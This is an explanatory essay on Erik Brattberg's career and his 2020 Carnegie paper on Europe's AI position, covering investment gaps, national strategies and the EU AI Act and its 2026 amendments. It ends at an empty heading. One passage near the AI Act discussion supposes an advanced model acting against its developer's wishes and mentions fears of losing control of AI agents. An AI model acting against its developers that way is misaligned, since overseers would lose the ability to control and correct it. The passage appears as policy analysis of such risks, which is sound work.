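# Erik Brattberg on Europe's place in the global AI race

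## Brattberg's career and the European debate he joined

Erik Brattberg is a Washington-based specialist in European politics and Europe's relations with the United States. He directed the Europe Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, from 2017 until around the start of 2022, and has since worked as a consultant to companies. In discussions of artificial intelligence, he is known mainly for the working paper *Europe and AI* (July 2020), which he wrote with Raluca Csernatoni and Venesa Rugova. They asked whether the European Union could become a leading AI power and concluded that Europe had real assets but was "punching far below its weight".

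Brattberg came to AI from foreign policy. During his Carnegie years, the Center for Transatlantic Relations, a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, listed his expertise as transatlantic relations, European politics, Nordic security and Sweden, but not technology. A profile from the same period by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, listed European approaches to AI and disinformation alongside NATO, American policy toward the EU, and Europe's relations with China and the rest of Asia. In keeping with that background, he writes about AI as a matter of markets, rules and power between states.

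### From think tanks to consulting

Brattberg holds two political science degrees from Uppsala University in Sweden and a master's in foreign service from Georgetown University in Washington, where he was a Fulbright scholar. He began his career at Sweden's mission to the United Nations in New York, according to a biography from the Delphi Forum, an annual policy conference in Greece. He then held a series of research posts, most of them undated in his biographies. The fullest list comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he was also a senior fellow. It includes the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the European Council on Foreign Relations and the European Policy Centre in Brussels. He was a fellow at the German Marshall Fund in 2014, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which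 advises Congress.

Fellows at such institutes research, write, and speak at conferences, often for a year or two at a time. Brattberg's next job involved more administration. He was director for special projects and a senior fellow at the McCain Institute, part of Arizona State University, where he helped launch a fellowship named after Henry Kissinger, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile of him.

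The Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced on 27 March that Brattberg would direct its Europe Program. It also introduced a separate program on technology and international affairs, covering cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Brattberg therefore worked on AI from a regional program, while Carnegie's AI policy specialists belonged to the technology program. Carnegie described his program as studying politics and security within Europe, transatlantic relations and Europe's role in the world. The program worked with Carnegie's Brussels office and brought American and European policymakers together with experts. Brattberg also testified before the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee and the US-China commission.

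In January 2022 Brattberg moved into advisory work, joining Albright Stonebridge Group, part of Dentons Global Advisors, as a senior vice president for Europe and Eurasia (Dentons Global Advisors, 2022). The firm, which former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright co-founded, helps clients deal with governments and regulators in foreign markets, a service it calls commercial diplomacy. James O'Brien, the head of the practice, said Brattberg's knowledge of European policy and business would be "of tremendous value to our clients". Brattberg later became an associate partner. DGA Group, the firm's later parent brand, said he advised global clients on European regulation, entering and expanding in European markets, and managing relations with important people there.

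Brattberg has since left Albright Stonebridge. The Sofia Forum, another conference, lists him as managing partner and co-founder of Brzezinski Global Strategies, a small Washington advisory firm for Central, Eastern and Northern Europe, and as co-founder of a venture-backed cybersecurity startup. The advisory firm's chief executive, according to the media database Grabien, is Mark Brzezinski, who was American ambassador to Poland until 2025. Brattberg probably made the move that year or later, though the biographies don't give a date. He also remains a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center, a role that RUSI, a British defence institute, lists alongside the Brzezinski job. Nonresident fellows write and speak under a think tank's name but earn their living elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's profile still carries his old Albright Stonebridge title and lists EU digital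 and technology policy as part of his current work.

Brattberg's change of employer affects how to read him. A think-tank director publishes arguments that anyone can check against the evidence, while most of a consultant's advice to paying clients stays private. Carnegie's publications carry a notice that it takes no institutional positions and that the views are the authors' own. When a consultant comments publicly on, say, EU technology rules, a client may have a financial interest in them, and a careful reader would want to know. Brattberg's biographies name no clients at Albright Stonebridge, and there is no evidence that client work has shaped his public statements. He had also done some consulting before he joined the firm, since his Carnegie profile mentioned past work for Oxford Analytica and Spitzberg Partners. The AI paper came out eighteen months before he joined Albright Stonebridge,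 so that job could not have influenced it.

### His writing on technology

His published work on technology, or on transatlantic policy with technology as one of its themes, is short enough to list:

- 27 December 2018: *Huawei and Europe's 5G Conundrum*, with Philippe Le Corre, in the National Interest, on Chinese equipment in Europe's fifth-generation mobile networks.
- 18 March 2019: *Should Europe Buy Chinese 5G Technology?*, alone, a Carnegie commentary on whether European governments should let Huawei build their networks.
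- 10 June 2020: *Forget the G-7, Build the D-10*, with Ben Judah, in Foreign Policy, on a proposed group of ten democracies.
- 9 July 2020: *Europe and AI*, with Csernatoni and Rugova. The exact day comes from the bibliography at European Sources Online.
- 6 October 2020: *Reimagining Transatlantic Relations*, with Dan Baer, a Carnegie collection that includes a chapter on cyberspace.
- 23 December 2020: *Reinventing Transatlantic Relations on Climate, Democracy, and Technology*, alone, a Carnegie paper with digital technology as one of its three priorities.
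- 6 May 2021: *Transatlantic Relations After Biden's First 100 Days*, alone, which counted technology among the issues still stuck.
- 20 January 2022: *How the Transatlantic Relationship Has Evolved, One Year Into the Biden Administration*, as one of fourteen authors.
- 7 October 2024: a chapter on transatlantic trade, alone, in the Atlantic Council report *Transatlantic horizons*, by Fried, Fleck and colleagues.

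Only one of the nine works, the 2020 paper, is about AI, and Brattberg wrote it with two other people. One of them, Csernatoni, a researcher at Carnegie Europe, has written about the topic for longer. She discussed the EU's plans in *An Ambitious Agenda or Big Words?* (2019), and in *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) she warned that the EU's turn toward deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a setter of norms. Nothing Brattberg has published commits him to her conclusions. The arguments of the 2020 paper belong to all three authors, even though his name comes first.

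The 2024 trade chapter is the only signed piece that is easy to find from Brattberg's consulting years after Carnegie. The Atlantic Council gave the digital chapter in that report to Frances Burwell. His biographies describe him as a frequent commentator for Bloomberg, CNN, the BBC and other broadcasters, so he may well have spoken about AI on air. But no signed commentary, interview or press quotation by him on AI from 2022 to 2026 has come to light, so one can only guess his views on the release of ChatGPT and the EU's adoption of its AI Act in 2024.

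### Europe between 2018 and 2020

When Brattberg and Le Corre published their Huawei article at the end of 2018, Europeans relied on foreign products for much of their digital life. Brattberg and colleagues later listed the world's most highly valued digital companies as Google, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, all American. China's Huawei, a newer arrival, had become the EU's top supplier of telecommunications equipment, and the first Trump administration was pressing allies to keep it out of their new networks. Europe had two large equipment makers, Nokia and Ericsson, but no internet company of comparable size. France, Germany and others had spent decades trying to build national champions in technology, "usually with little impact", according to the 2020 paper.

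The EU did have a large market and a habit of writing rules for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data. It applies even to companies outside Europe if they offer services to people inside it, and it allows fines of up to four percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica affair at Facebook had done much to intensify the politics of privacy in Europe. In October 2019, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2019) called Europe "the gold standard for data privacy globally".

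It was natural to try the same approach on AI. Ursula von der Leyen became president of the European Commission, the EU executive that drafts its laws, in December 2019, having promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. By that deadline, in February 2020, the Commission had published a white paper, or consultation document, but a binding law took another four years. On the same day as the white paper, the Commission published a data strategy, which proposed a single European market for data and a European alternative to foreign cloud services. The timing was awkward because Britain, home to what Brattberg and colleagues considered Europe's most important AI hub, had left the EU less than three weeks earlier, and the coronavirus pandemic was about to disrupt budgets across the continent.

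Several terms in the debate overlap. The oldest is the digital single market, the EU's project to remove national barriers to digital trade, services and data flows among its member states. It is meant to let a startup in Portugal sell to customers in Finland, and learn from their data, under one set of rules. The Commission launched its strategy in 2015 with thirty proposed laws, and by February 2019 the EU's institutions had agreed on twenty-eight of them. Brattberg and colleagues still treated completing the market as Europe's first task in AI, because remaining barriers to data flows and diverging national rules kept companies from growing across borders.

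The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules abroad through the market. (Bradford was, as it happens, another of the fourteen authors of the January 2022 Carnegie commentary.) A company that wants European customers has to follow European law. Once it has rebuilt its product to comply, running a second version for everyone else often costs more than it saves, so it applies the European rule elsewhere too, and no foreign parliament has to vote on anything. The GDPR is the standard example. For the most visible trace of the effect, the Tech for Humanity Lab at Virginia Tech points to the requests to accept cookies that now greet people far outside the EU. (The cookie rule itself comes from an older directive; the GDPR tightened what counts as consent.)

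The EU hoped to export trustworthy AI by this route. A Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines defined the term as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The commercial idea was that buyers would come to prefer systems they could trust, so strict rules would help sell European products. Brattberg and colleagues found the idea distinctive but were unsure whether it would work, and they left open the possibility that such concepts were "merely empty slogans".

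Digital sovereignty, or technological sovereignty, means Europe's ability to make its own choices about technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, made it a theme of the new Commission: "we have to work on our technological sovereignty." The definition has stayed the same, but the main concern has shifted from Chinese suppliers, the worry in Brattberg and Le Corre's 2018 article, to the United States. An Atlantic Council analysis attributes the change to the second Trump administration's hostility toward the EU, which led even the most pro-American European leaders to doubt Washington's reliability. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology. That November Germany's chancellor and France's president attended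 a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin (Burwell and Propp, 2026). By the summer of 2026 the term could refer to Brussels's eagerness to rely less on American infrastructure, as it does in DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). The Commission now has a vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy", Henna Virkkunen (The Irish Times, 2026). Readers of the 2020 paper have to set this later meaning aside, because the paper dates from a time when a close partnership with Washington still looked like the obvious course.

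Strategic autonomy is the broader ambition for the EU to be able to act in foreign, security and economic policy without relying on others. The term began in defence policy. Brattberg and Le Corre wrote in 2018 that the European debate about it was "too narrow" because it focused on independence from the Trump administration in foreign policy and neglected Europe's position in the digital economy. They wanted more European spending on research, a preference for European alternatives to Huawei and tighter screening of foreign investment. A year and a half later, Brattberg and his co-authors on the AI paper made a similar criticism of Europe's military debate, writing that it left out emerging technologies such as AI.

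## The 2020 Carnegie paper on Europe's strengths and weaknesses in AI

For the 2020 paper, Brattberg and colleagues used figures already published by consultancies, business groups and the European Commission, and read European governments' AI strategies. Their only new figures came from simple calculations, such as a yearly average for German spending. They compared Europe with the United States and China on market share, on investment and innovation, and on regulation and ethics, and found Europe clearly ahead only on regulation. They thought Europe had considerable potential but was wasting it, and concluded that it was "punching far below its weight".

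According to the 2020 Carnegie paper, Europe's strengths in AI included a large manufacturing industry, experience with robotics and cars, and excellent researchers. European companies were also ahead of American and Chinese ones in adopting robotic process automation, software that takes over routine office work. But Europeans had more trouble turning research into products. Private spending on research and innovation was 1.3 percent of GDP in the EU, compared with 2 percent in the United States and 3.3 percent in South Korea. American companies had also bought several of Europe's best digital companies, including Skype, bought by Microsoft, and Shazam, bought by Apple.

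### The evidence on competitiveness

Most of the case for European weakness rests on three comparisons:

| Indicator | Europe | America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI startups, 2018 study | 769 (Europe) | 1,393 (US) | 383 (China) |
| Investment in AI, 2016 | €2.4–3.2 billion (Europe) | €12.1–18.6 billion (North America) | €6.5–9.7 billion (Asia) |
| Startups worth over $1 billion, 2019 source | 33 (EU) | 151 (US) | 83 (China) |

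Only the first two rows are about AI. The third row counts startups of every kind, so it is evidence about how well young companies grow in general.

Europe had 769 AI startups, 55 percent of the United States' 1,393. Its investment was only 17 to 20 percent of North America's, depending on whether one compares the high or low estimates. Together, these ratios imply that a European startup had roughly a third as much money behind it as an American one. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different years, North America includes Canada, and some of the money went to companies that were not startups. Still, it suggests that Europeans were founding a fair number of AI companies but not funding them on the American scale.

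The Commission's February 2020 white paper made the investment gap look smaller by comparing the top of Europe's range with the bottom of the ranges for North America and Asia. Using the same 2016 estimates, it cited €3.2 billion in Europe, about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia, which put Europe at 26 percent of the North American level. Brattberg and colleagues reproduced both the full ranges and the Commission's version without remarking on the difference. The mismatch looks more like carelessness than spin, because the Commission was arguing for more investment at the time and a smaller gap weakened its case.

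A bigger problem is that "Europe" changes meaning from row to row. The startup figure includes Britain. The count of billion-dollar startups covers the EU, but it dates from September 2019, when Britain was still a member. Britain had left by the time the paper came out, and it accounted for nearly a fifth of the EU's AI researchers and nearly 40 percent of the European AI firms that had raised at least $1 million. So the EU that would have to act on the paper's advice was much weaker than the Europe in its statistics. Definitions of an AI company also vary. The paper counts 1,000 in London alone, but only 769 startups on the whole continent.

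### Why Europe lagged

The authors blamed Europe's weaknesses in AI on the EU's fragmented digital market, difficulty in attracting people and outside investment, and weak commercial competitiveness. They listed these causes separately, but one can link them using the rest of the paper. Startups grow slowly in a divided market, so investors expect smaller returns and put their money elsewhere. As Europe falls behind in developing and using AI, researchers move abroad, which slows it further. The authors called this last step a "vicious cycle" that would be hard to break.

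The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their own evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Israel had 362 AI startups in the 2018 study, almost as many as China, despite a home market of about nine million people. Its small home market did not stop Israelis from founding AI companies, though a count of startups cannot show whether it stopped those companies from growing.

### National strategies

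The authors found fragmentation in government plans too, since European countries had mostly drawn up their AI strategies without much consultation. They looked closely at seven, and five of these show the range:

| Country and date | Money | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion of public money by 2022 | Direction from the top, with priority for health, the environment, transport and defence | Risk that central control slows innovation; a thinner AI research base than Britain's or Germany's |
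| Germany, November 2018 | €3 billion, or about €500 million a year | Twelve areas of action, with emphasis on research and its transfer to industry | Little detail on how to divide the money; university pay too low for top researchers |
| UK, 2018 | Nearly £1 billion, partly from industry and universities | A "sector deal" between government, business and academia | No clear timetable; no provision for Brexit without a deal |
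| Finland, December 2017 | No total in the paper | Bottom-up, with mass training in the basics of AI | Fewer resources than larger countries |
| Estonia, July 2019 | At least €10 million | Government as an early user of AI | No long-term plan beyond 2021 |

The funding totals are hard to compare. Germany's covers a longer period than France's, and up to £342 million of the British package was state funding that ministers had already announced. Brattberg and colleagues rated the French strategy among the most ambitious because it had specific policies and a timeline, though they doubted that so much government direction would produce a lasting private industry. Germany's plan had more money but was vaguer. Britain had London's startups and investors but a history of failing to commercialise its research.

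Finland and Estonia could not compete on spending, so they concentrated on using AI. Finland set out to teach the basics to 1 percent of its population, about 55,000 people, through a free online course that it later offered to the rest of the EU. Estonia had at least 23 AI applications running in its public sector by October 2019 and wanted 50 by the end of 2020, including a planned "AI judge" for some small claims. Government budgets also don't include all spending on AI. Sweden's strategy committed no dedicated funds, but a Wallenberg research programme there planned to put €520 million into AI by 2029, some fifty times Estonia's minimum.

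Many of the strategies had no measurable goals, and the governments did not share a definition of AI. The authors were unsure whether the plans added up to "anything resembling a coherent Europe-wide approach".

### The eleven recommendations

The paper ends with eleven recommendations to the EU and its member states:

1. Complete the digital single market.
2. Pursue technological sovereignty without cutting Europe off from global supply chains.
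3. Lead on standards and regulation.
4. Earn citizens' trust in AI, especially where governments use it.
5. Build an AI ecosystem that spans Europe.
6. Align the national strategies.
7. Protect technologies with both civilian and military uses.
8. Keep cooperation between the EU and Britain close.
9. Talk more with the United States about AI.
10. Engage other countries on AI ethics.
11. Treat AI as part of strategic autonomy.

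The single market comes first because the authors thought most of the rest depended on it. They wanted the Commission to prioritize it in the EU's 2021–2027 budget and to prevent member states from passing conflicting AI laws. They also warned against setting high barriers to outsiders once the market was complete, because European companies would still need foreign investment and technology.

They used "ecosystem" to mean the connections between universities, startups, investors and large companies. Their proposals included more research funding, regional clusters, and progress on the capital markets union, an EU project to make it easier to invest across national borders. They advised Europe to specialise where it could plausibly lead, for instance in low-power electronics, robotics, cars and healthcare. This is sensible, but their list of promising sectors was not very selective, since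 it also included energy, financial services and agriculture.

Brattberg and his coauthors asked every government to finish a national AI strategy with specific actions, then align it with the others through an updated EU plan. They did not want identical strategies, since countries have different strengths. They left open the main political difficulty, which is who would decide what each country should do.

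The paper's most practical idea for Britain was to let British universities take part in EU research programmes, as Israeli universities already did. Britain joined Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, as an associated country in January 2024, three years after it left the single market.

The last recommendation was about defence. The authors feared that American and European militaries would find it harder to fight together if the American military adopted AI much faster. They suggested using the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, and writing military doctrine for AI to go with the new equipment. They noted that the Commission's white paper left out military AI altogether. They also worried that armies and companies racing to be first might neglect safety.

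### Europe's position in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020 the investment gap has grown much wider. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $20.9 billion into European ones, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States alone thus attracted almost fourteen times as much as Europe, up from five or six times as much for all of North America in 2016. The 2016 and 2025 figures use different definitions, but American investment also rose by 160 percent in a single year, while Europe's rose by 7 percent.

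Europe had more private AI investment than China, which received $12.4 billion. But Stanford HAI counts only private money, and Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The European total also includes $5.9 billion for Britain. The rest of Europe attracted about 5 percent as much private investment as the United States.

The Commission had hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment to the EU over the 2020s, which looked ambitious compared with the €3.2 billion invested in 2016. In 2025, private investment alone came fairly close to that target in Europe as a whole, but Europe still fell much further behind the United States because American investors were spending hundreds of billions.

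Europe has kept up better in the number of companies than in investment. In 2025, 639 European AI companies received their first recorded funding, about a third of the 1,953 in the United States. Dividing total investment by these counts gives about $33 million per new company in Europe and $146 million in the United States. Older companies received some of that investment, so these figures are not average funding rounds. Still, the pattern that Brattberg and colleagues found has become more pronounced.

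Europe is weakest in the most advanced models. American institutions produced 50 of the 2025 AI models that the research group Epoch AI considers notable, Chinese institutions produced 30, and European institutions produced two, one British and one French, according to a Stanford HAI report. The selection involves judgement, but no reasonable change to the criteria would close a gap that large. France's Mistral, the only European company in the report's revenue comparison, was earning at a rate of about $400 million a year, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

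Training and running such models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Europe has few of them. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving at most 18 percent for everyone else. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, gives an estimate of under 5 percent for the EU, and *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, projects about 5 percent for Europe in 2031. Counting by location also somewhat overstates Europe's position, because five American companies own an estimated 71 percent of all AI computing power, wherever it is located.

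Europe does better in publicly funded supercomputing. JUPITER, a European machine, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that coordinates such projects. But rankings of scientific supercomputers are a poor guide to AI capacity. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 Germany and France, both long-standing leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI chip clusters.

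Europe may not lag behind America in using AI. In a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI, 91 percent of European respondents and 90 percent of North American ones said their organisation used AI in at least one function. The EU's statistics agency found much lower use in Europe. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, its data show that 20 percent of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. The official figure is a better guide to ordinary European firms, but only the McKinsey survey compares the two continents on the same question, so the apparent parity deserves some caution.

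The EU's main response on computing is a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven of them. It hopes for more than €10 billion from the EU and national governments and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Even the full €30 billion would be of the same order as the $40 billion OpenAI raised in one round in March 2025. In November 2026, EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* still listed the gigafactories as a future project, alongside a growing network of smaller "AI factories".

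In September 2026, a summit in Brussels promoted the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's strategy for AI adoption. The Commission sponsored the article announcing the summit, Tech.eu's *Apply AI Summit brings Europe's push for real-world AI adoption to Brussels* (2026), so the article is not evidence that the strategy is working.

### Whether fragmentation still explains the gap

Brattberg and colleagues said an AI industry needs computing power, among other things, and described EU plans to fund supercomputers, but they did not compare how much computing power each region had. They also did not count leading models or the revenue of AI companies, which hardly existed as a measure in July 2020. OpenAI had published GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's models, only six weeks earlier. By 2026, Carnegie researchers had made infrastructure the main subject. In *The Compute Coalition*, written with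 Teddy Tawil, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argued that infrastructure would shape the global balance of power.

The missing indicators affect the explanation for Europe's lag as well as the measurement of it. The EU's digital market was probably no more divided in 2025 than in 2016, given how many single-market laws had passed in between. Its divisions alone therefore probably don't explain why Europe's investment fell from about a fifth of North America's to 7 percent of the American total. The cost of competing also rose. Investors worldwide made 28 AI deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

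Scarce capital therefore looks like a better explanation for Europe's absence from the frontier, though it is hard to separate from the original one. Investors may hold back because they expect a European company to grow slowly across 27 countries. The United States offers a partial check, since all fifty states share one large market. California took over 75 percent of the country's private AI investment in 2025, and more than half the states received less than $100 million each. A single market evidently does not spread AI companies around. It may help one strong cluster draw customers and money from a whole continent, in which case completing Europe's market would mostly benefit places like Paris.

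Expensive energy is another common explanation, but the best available evidence is indirect. In the World Bank study *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing services among 85 countries. He found that production costs differed by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because chips and other hardware account for most of the cost and are priced similarly everywhere. He was studying whether developing countries could profit from cheap power, not why Europe lags, and a cost model is of little use for estimating how long a data centre waits for a grid connection. Still, if he is right, high electricity prices alone cannot explain a fourteenfold gap in investment.

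The talent part of the 2020 argument has held up less well. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The investment gap grew anyway, so a growing influx of researchers to the United States cannot have widened it. The 89 percent figure covers migrants from all countries, so it does not show that Europe is keeping its own talent, and the United States still has more AI specialists than any other country.

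Fragmentation may matter more for ordinary businesses, though probably in a different form from the one Brattberg and his colleagues stressed. In 2025, 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2 percent of Romanian firms, even though both countries are in the single market. Brattberg and his colleagues had already noticed that northern Europe was generally ahead of the south and east. EU-wide rules can't explain such a large difference between members, so national conditions such as skills, income and earlier investment in digital technology probably do. That supports their less prominent advice that countries slow to digitise should learn from Estonia.

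## Whether the EU can lead in AI by setting the rules

In their 2020 Carnegie paper, Brattberg and colleagues put Europe ahead only on regulation, so their hopes for European leadership depended heavily on what rules could achieve. They discussed two possible benefits, often together. Other governments could model their AI rules on the EU's, and customers could prefer trustworthy European AI to American or Chinese products. They thought the influence on other governments was likely. They were less sure about the sales argument, which they presented mainly as the Commission's reasoning that trustworthy AI could be the "silver bullet" for catching up.

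### Influence and sales

The EU's influence begins with the Brussels effect, in which foreign companies apply EU rules to products they sell elsewhere. This happens only if regulators enforce the rules and companies would rather comply everywhere than leave Europe or make a separate version for it. For the rules to enter foreign law, legislators elsewhere must also decide to copy them, perhaps because their own companies already comply and want domestic competitors to do the same.

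Trustworthiness will help European companies sell AI only if buyers care enough about it to pay more or accept a weaker product, and can tell which products deserve their trust. The companies must also comply with the rules better or more cheaply than foreign competitors, and make products good enough for buyers to consider.

EU rules could spread around the world without helping European companies sell anything. An American developer that wants European customers has to meet the same requirements as a French one, so compliance doesn't mark a product as European. Any advantage from complying shrinks as the rules spread, because competitors' products comply too. European companies might keep a head start from learning the rules early, or profit from Europe's reputation. But the GDPR is a discouraging precedent, because it changed privacy practices far beyond Europe without producing a European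 rival to Google or Facebook.

The paper's recommendations include the claim that "the real race is for setting regulations, guidelines, and best practices", rather than for deploying AI as such. Just before the recommendations, the authors wrote that "regulation alone cannot be the main strategy". The statements are compatible if the first is about how people use AI and the second is about what a successful AI industry needs. Even so, the "real race" line overstates what the authors believed. Most of their other recommendations would help Europeans develop and adopt AI faster, including in their armed forces, and they would have had little reason to recommend this if they thought deployment didn't matter much.

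### The 2020 white paper

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 proposed new binding requirements only for "high-risk" AI. An application would qualify if it belonged to a sector where serious harm was likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and if the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system, for example, would normally not qualify, because that use is not risky enough. Recruitment software and remote facial recognition would count as high-risk in any sector.

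Developers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy, information for users and human oversight. Other developers could join a voluntary labelling scheme. In a draft, the Commission had considered banning real-time facial recognition, but it dropped the idea.

Brattberg and colleagues called the white paper "a positive step" but objected that it did not define high-risk AI clearly. The objection was mostly fair. The two-part test was a rough definition, but it depended on whether risks were "significant", and the Commission left the full list of sectors for later. In 2020, a company planning software to screen insurance claims could not have known whether the rules would cover it.

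The authors were also wary of *ex ante* regulation, rules that lawmakers write before a technology has done much harm. Lawmakers may misjudge the dangers, and companies may give up on products that would have been harmless. The authors gave less attention to the risk of waiting. By the time the harms are obvious, an industry may have come to depend on the absence of rules, as happened with online privacy.

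Their remaining objections concerned the GDPR. Its limits on using personal data could leave European developers with less training data than their rivals. American companies face the same limits in Europe, but a European startup usually begins with customers at home, so more of its data falls under the restrictions. They also doubted that the GDPR's success abroad was a good guide for AI rules, because AI was "still very much an emerging technology". Elsewhere they suggested that the same law could become a "unique comparative advantage", depending on how authorities interpreted and enforced it. They did not say which effect they expected to be larger.

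### Self-regulation and the risks the paper covered

For low-risk uses, the authors thought it "might be better to have companies self-regulate". However, they were sceptical when they discussed the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, but were not binding. The authors doubted that companies would police themselves, given their record on privacy, and wanted them to be legally accountable so that people could challenge decisions made with AI.

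These positions are compatible if laws cover dangerous uses and companies handle the rest. But that division needs a clear boundary, and the authors had just complained that the white paper lacked one. Their privacy example, the Cambridge Analytica affair, is also awkward because the data came from a personality quiz on Facebook, which few regulators would have classed as high-risk beforehand. The combination can work only if regulators can reclassify a use as high-risk when it turns out to be harmful.

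The paper covers the risks of AI fairly briefly. Besides warning of a race that neglected safety, Brattberg and his co-authors worried that automation would put people out of work and drive some of them toward populist parties, which could destabilise democracies. They also discussed biased algorithms, and surveillance both in China and in the pandemic measures that European governments might adopt. They did not discuss humans losing control of advanced AI. The closest they came was to mention that Estonian experts call AI "Kratt", after a mythical creature that serves its master but can turn bad if left idle.

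That omission was ordinary in European policy writing in 2020 but would be conspicuous now. In September 2026, *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, from the Brussels think tank CEPS, described a divisive debate over catastrophic risks and said that AI agents had worsened fears of losing control. The omission also matters for the 2020 paper's regulatory advice because the paper, like the Commission, sorted AI by what people use it for. If a model can act against its developer's wishes, the danger comes from the model itself, and a list of risky uses is a poor way to catch it.

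### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law on 12 July 2024. Brattberg is not known to have commented on it publicly.

Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act's structure draws more on product safety law than on the GDPR. In European product safety law, legislators set general requirements and standards bodies write the technical details. If a manufacturer follows an official standard, regulators presume that its product complies.

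The Act has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, carry requirements much like those in the white paper. Some other systems, including chatbots, carry disclosure duties. The rest carry almost no requirements, which is roughly what Brattberg and colleagues wanted for low-risk AI.

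General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, don't fit this scheme because they have no single use. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on them, so the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one. Developers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details and lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess.

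Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, sees a tension between the binding Act and the voluntary code, which gives large technology companies a part in governing themselves. This is odd by the standards of the 2020 paper, which reserved self-regulation for the least risky AI. Still, the arrangement is firmer than the 2019 ethics guidelines, because a company that refuses to sign the code has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

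### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, shows that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

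| Rules | Now apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
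| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also eased requirements for some businesses, but it added a ban and, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), expanded the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. By early December 2026, however, the part of the Act based most directly on the white paper did not yet apply to anyone.

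The delay supports much of what Brattberg and colleagues said in 2020. The Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk only on 19 May 2026, less than three months before companies were originally supposed to comply (Inside Privacy, 2026). The guidelines fill three documents and are not binding. Brattberg and colleagues' worry about writing rules early also looks reasonable, since the 2021 proposal did not cover what soon became the most important kind of AI, though lawmakers filled that gap before passing the law. It is hard to know whether the high-risk rules have deterred innovation. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but none has had to follow the rules yet.

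Critics disagree about what the EU should do next. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Others think the EU has protected people too little. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, one of the main problems the white paper was meant to address. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

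### Influence on companies and governments abroad

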